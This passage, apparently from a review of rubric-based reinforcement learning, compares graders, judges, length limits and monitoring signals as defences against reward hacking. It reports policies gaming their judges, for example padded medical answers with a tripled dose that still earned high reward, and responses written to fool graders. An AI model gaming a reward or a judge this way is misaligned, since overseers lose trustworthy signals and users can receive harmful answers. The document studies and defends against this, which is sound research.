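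If a response fails an essential criterion, its whole reward is zero. Under this rule, the medical answer with three times the recommended dose would have earned zero instead of the 0.81 it earned under explicit aggregation. To counter saturation, the system also spreads out the scores for each criterion within a group, but if the whole group fails a criterion, no response in it can get more than half credit for that criterion.

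Yu and colleagues then tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 abnormal ones. The last two columns show how often it gave credit that two kinds of abnormal response didn't deserve:

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
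| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

A test on ordinary responses would have given no reason to prefer the full system. The gaps on abnormal responses are modest, but they matter more in training, where a policy that receives an undeserved reward for a response will produce more like it. Yu and colleagues didn't train policies with the weaker graders, so the size of that effect is unknown.

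The paper compares its system with a verifiable reward for the final answer alone. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were 77.7 to 78.2 with the system, depending on the training data, 76.4 to 77.4 with the verifiable reward, and 73.5 for the untrained model. Most of these tasks have known answers. Grading a travel plan or an essay would depend far more on the judge.

Comparing outputs with a fixed outside reference can reveal a fault that the whole group shares. The frontier models detected the bloated medical answers when they compared them with the untrained model's. But the comparison can fail as a reward when every output loses to the reference, as happened with QUEST's win, tie or lose reward, so it is more dependable for monitoring a run than for training the policy.

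Length rules are easy to apply, and an absolute limit can't drift during training. Yu and colleagues give no reward to any response over a set limit. This stops runaway length but doesn't prevent padding below the limit, and to set the limit, a developer has to know how long a good research report should be.

A judge that isn't used in training can show when to stop training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues could afford it only for occasional checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. That gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' reward peaked. A judge kept out of training can still share the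 training judge's biases, as GPT-4 did when it favored the 710-word answers, so occasional human ratings are still worth paying for.

### Format or judge?

These experiments show much more about judges than about grading formats. Changing the judge while keeping the same rubrics and format cut the final share of wrong medical credits from 65% to about 20%. No comparable experiment changes only the format and tracks both resulting policies with an outside judge.

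Cao and colleagues come closest to answering this question, but their two judges had different instructions. The judge that scored responses was told to penalise self-praise and attempts to influence the verdict, but the judge that compared them was not. Only the comparisons had a length adjustment. Jia and colleagues found that a scalar reward model led to more hacking than Writing-Zero's pairwise judge, but these graders also differed in more than format. *Tournament-GRPO* kept the judge and criteria fixed across formats, but used the same judge to grade the finished reports. If both policies had learned to exploit that judge, it would be impossible to tell from the scores which had exploited it more.
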